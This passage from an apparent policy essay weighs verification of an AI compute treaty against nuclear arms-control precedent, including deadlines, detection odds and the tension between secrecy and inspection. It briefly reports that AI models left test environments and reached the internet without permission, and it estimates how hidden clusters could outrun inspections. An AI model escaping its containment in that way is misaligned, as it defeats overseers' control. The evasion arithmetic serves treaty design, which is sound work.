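Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for the steps between suspicion and inspection. A government that suspects a breach notifies the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the host has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation alone.

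Even if the Council decided instantly, the draft's procedure could take six days. In that time, about 1,950 H100s running at half their peak speed with 8-bit precision can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of that size could finish before inspectors arrived, even if another government suspected it from the start. With 390 H100s, the run takes 30 days, so other governments would have 24 days to become suspicious. The draft lets a government take emergency action without waiting for the procedure, which saves time but increases the risk of acting on a mistake. Inspectors already stationed at a declared site could respond much faster.

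The IAEA's monthly goal would not work for training. A banned run on 10,000 H100s takes 1.2 days, so inspectors who visited a site once a month would have about a 4% chance of being there during the run, even if they could recognise any banned run they saw. Inspectors who arrive after a theft of plutonium, by contrast, can still find the material missing.

Short runs also weaken the reassurance that nuclear history offers about secret sites. If spies, satellites and informants together have a 5% chance each month of exposing a secret project, the chance that they expose it within n months is:

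**1 − 0.95^n**

If monitors have a 5% chance of detecting a violation each month, their chance of detecting a secret enrichment plant over the three years it might take to build is 84%. For a one-month training run, it is 5%. A chip register would give other governments more time, because a violator who had to hide the chips for a year beforehand would face a 49% chance of exposure over the 13 months. Unless monitors could also detect these preparations, they would have to be much better at finding secret training than earlier monitors were at finding secret enrichment plants.

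### Assurance against secrecy

The obvious answer is more inspection, but inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman start from a puzzle. Arms races cost both sides money, and an agreement could often leave them in the same relative position for less. They argue that states seldom reach one because the monitoring that would assure each side of the other's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to attack. An agreement is possible only if:

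**transparency needed for assurance ≤ transparency that a state can safely allow**

Inspectors who looked closely enough at a shared data centre to rule out a banned run might learn the secrets of everyone who uses the centre.

This problem interrupted monitoring even under the 1987 missile treaty, which had unusually intrusive inspections. American inspectors X-rayed some of the containers leaving the Votkinsk missile factory, because a stage of the permitted SS-25 missile looked much like one from the banned SS-20. In March 1990 the Soviets objected to the American procedures and refused to allow the X-rays for ten days, until the two sides changed the procedures. No one suggests that the Soviets smuggled out a banned missile then, but a ten-day interruption at an AI data centre would give about 1,200 H100s enough time to finish a run at the draft's limit.

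Daley argues that better technology will not necessarily ease the conflict between assurance and secrecy, because software that can recognise a banned training run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless. A series of reports on total chip use may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of broken chips may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, even a limited report might help a rival predict when the next model will be ready. The rival can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI, so a government deciding what to disclose has to consider what future systems could learn from it.

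Daley's main point is that these problems make each other worse. Tighter monitoring exposes more secrets, so the inspected state asks for limits on it. The limits leave some doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand tighter monitoring.

Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that engineers and lawyers can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state would need to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they should not see. Daley grants that nobody knows whether this can work for large-scale computing when the opponent is a powerful state.

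Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that could measure plutonium from a weapon behind an "information barrier". The measurements stayed inside the machine, and the inspector saw only a green or red light showing whether the object matched its description. No treaty has used the instruments. The inspector has to trust that the machine is not rigged, and the warhead's owner has to trust that it leaks nothing. A device that certified AI training runs would raise the same two doubts. It would also have to recognise many kinds of software, while the nuclear instruments only had to check a few physical properties.

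### How much doubt to accept

Baker is more optimistic about the balance between assurance and secrecy, noting that states accepted inspectors and their equipment close to sensitive information in the nuclear case. Baker also argues that weak verification is itself dangerous. It makes cheating easier to get away with, gives other governments less chance to stop a cheater, and tempts each party to cheat first because it expects the others to cheat.

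Baker reaches a different conclusion from Coe and Vaynman partly because they study different cases. Baker looks at agreements that states concluded and put into practice, while Coe and Vaynman also ask why most rivals never reach one. The states in Baker's cases may have accepted the intrusion because their circumstances were unusually favourable. Baker's evidence shows that an AI treaty could be verifiable, but not how often states with similar problems have given up on an agreement.

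Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, warns AI researchers against demanding too much of verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), he and James McKeon argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They admit that this is difficult, because governments find it harder to set aside a possibility when its consequences would be worse. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. The equivalent fears in AI are that a superintelligence escapes control or that an adversary crosses an important threshold first.

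Panda and McKeon also say that writers on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks civilian programmes inside states, while arms control treaties let states check each other. In both, politics has been the main obstacle, though the available technology has also set limits. They still want the technical work to start now, before any political opening.

The low training limit proposed by Scher and colleagues comes from the kind of reasoning that Panda and McKeon criticise, and under that limit a few hundred hidden chips are a serious threat. A higher limit would let inspectors ignore small clusters and make a treaty easier to negotiate. But while a few undetected nuclear tests would not have ended the Cold War balance, a training limit set too high would be a fatal mistake that nobody could correct if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence. How much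 doubt is acceptable depends on how likely governments think that outcome is, and nuclear history is little help in estimating it.

### Is the nuclear record a success to copy?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 academic works that draw lessons from the nuclear comparison. In September 2026, Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a scholar of international relations, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the comparison makes AI governance look easier than it will be.

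LaRoche and Panda stress three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. States designed and built nuclear weapons, while private companies with strong commercial incentives build most advanced AI and move faster than governments can regulate. Nuclear material is easier to track than the components of AI. And AI has not had a disaster like Hiroshima that turned fear into political action. Several companies reported in 2026 that their models had left test environments and accessed the internet without permission. LaRoche and Panda think this alarmed Washington but was too remote from most people's lives to sustain support for lasting controls. They add that waiting for a disaster would be too dangerous.

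Some of these differences count more against a compute treaty than others. Data and algorithms are much harder to track than uranium, but chips are easier to count than plutonium powder. The IAEA already deals with private ownership, since companies run many of the reactors and enrichment plants that it inspects. Speed is a better objection, because an AI developer can put its data centre to a new use within a few months, which a power company cannot do with its reactor.

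Shocks smaller than Hiroshima have also changed nuclear policy. The IAEA strengthened its inspections after discovering Iraq's secret programme, although Iraq never built a bomb. Hiroshima alone did not produce a treaty, since the Baruch Plan failed the following year and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades later.

LaRoche and Panda also question how much credit the nuclear treaties deserve. American pressure and security guarantees stopped weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up partly because of the cost. Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraqi and Syrian facilities, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons anyway. This history does not prove that the treaties failed, because they may have helped in less visible ways, such as by making inspections normal. But an AI treaty modelled only on the inspections would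 lack the alliances, threats and bribes that did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, in War on the Rocks, adds another difference, that company heads can release a powerful model to the public. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, and a treaty that punished a state for secret training would not recall a published model. The podcast notes for *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) describe governing AI at home as harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A compute treaty would need domestic law in any case, since only a national government can order its companies to open their data centres.

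### Starting small

Supporters of a treaty can reply that nuclear controls, such as the 1963 test ban, also began with gaps. They can cite Baker's finding that the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspections began with research reactors and later covered all the nuclear facilities in a state. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting inspections of long-range ones.

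But some partial agreements have grown slowly or not at all. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without an inspection system and still has none. It took 33 years to get from the 1963 partial test ban to a comprehensive treaty, which has yet to enter into force. Baker's pattern comes from systems that succeeded, so it does not show how often a weak start leads to a strong system.

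In Appendix C of the draft, Scher and colleagues set out their own gradual path, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. Its first three stages move from joint statements to yearly disclosures to negotiated limits. The opening statement would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would fit the second stage, in which the two governments open secure channels. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth and last, the world builds it safely.

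The order of these stages could cause trouble, as it did with the Baruch Plan. According to SIPRI's *Verification*, the 1946 plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would give up national control of atomic energy only as far as each stage required. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and inspections afterwards. In Appendix C, each country discloses its data centres' locations before either accepts a limit. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, that is the hardest time to ask for transparency, because each side takes on the risk of disclosure without yet getting any restraint in return.

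Delay is a bigger problem. The scenario has no dates, and it restricts neither training nor research until the fourth stage. If the first three stages took five years, and compute needs fell threefold a year as the draft assumes, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would need only:

**10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP**

This is below the level at which the draft requires a developer to report a run, so the parties would have to rewrite the limits before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues acknowledge much of this danger when they argue against delaying a pause. They warn that during the delay more chips would spread, governments might build secret data centres, and someone might train a dangerous model.

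A partial treaty modelled on the 1963 test ban would start with a limit that each side could check from outside. Appendix C has no such stage, because its limits all take effect together. One would be hard to add for training, since satellites can find a large data centre but can't see what it is computing. A ceiling on the size of new data centres would be closer to the 1963 treaty. It would allow existing sites and small clusters, as the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, and each side could watch for breaches by satellite while the cooling plant was still being built. The parties would have to lower the ceiling as chips became more efficient.
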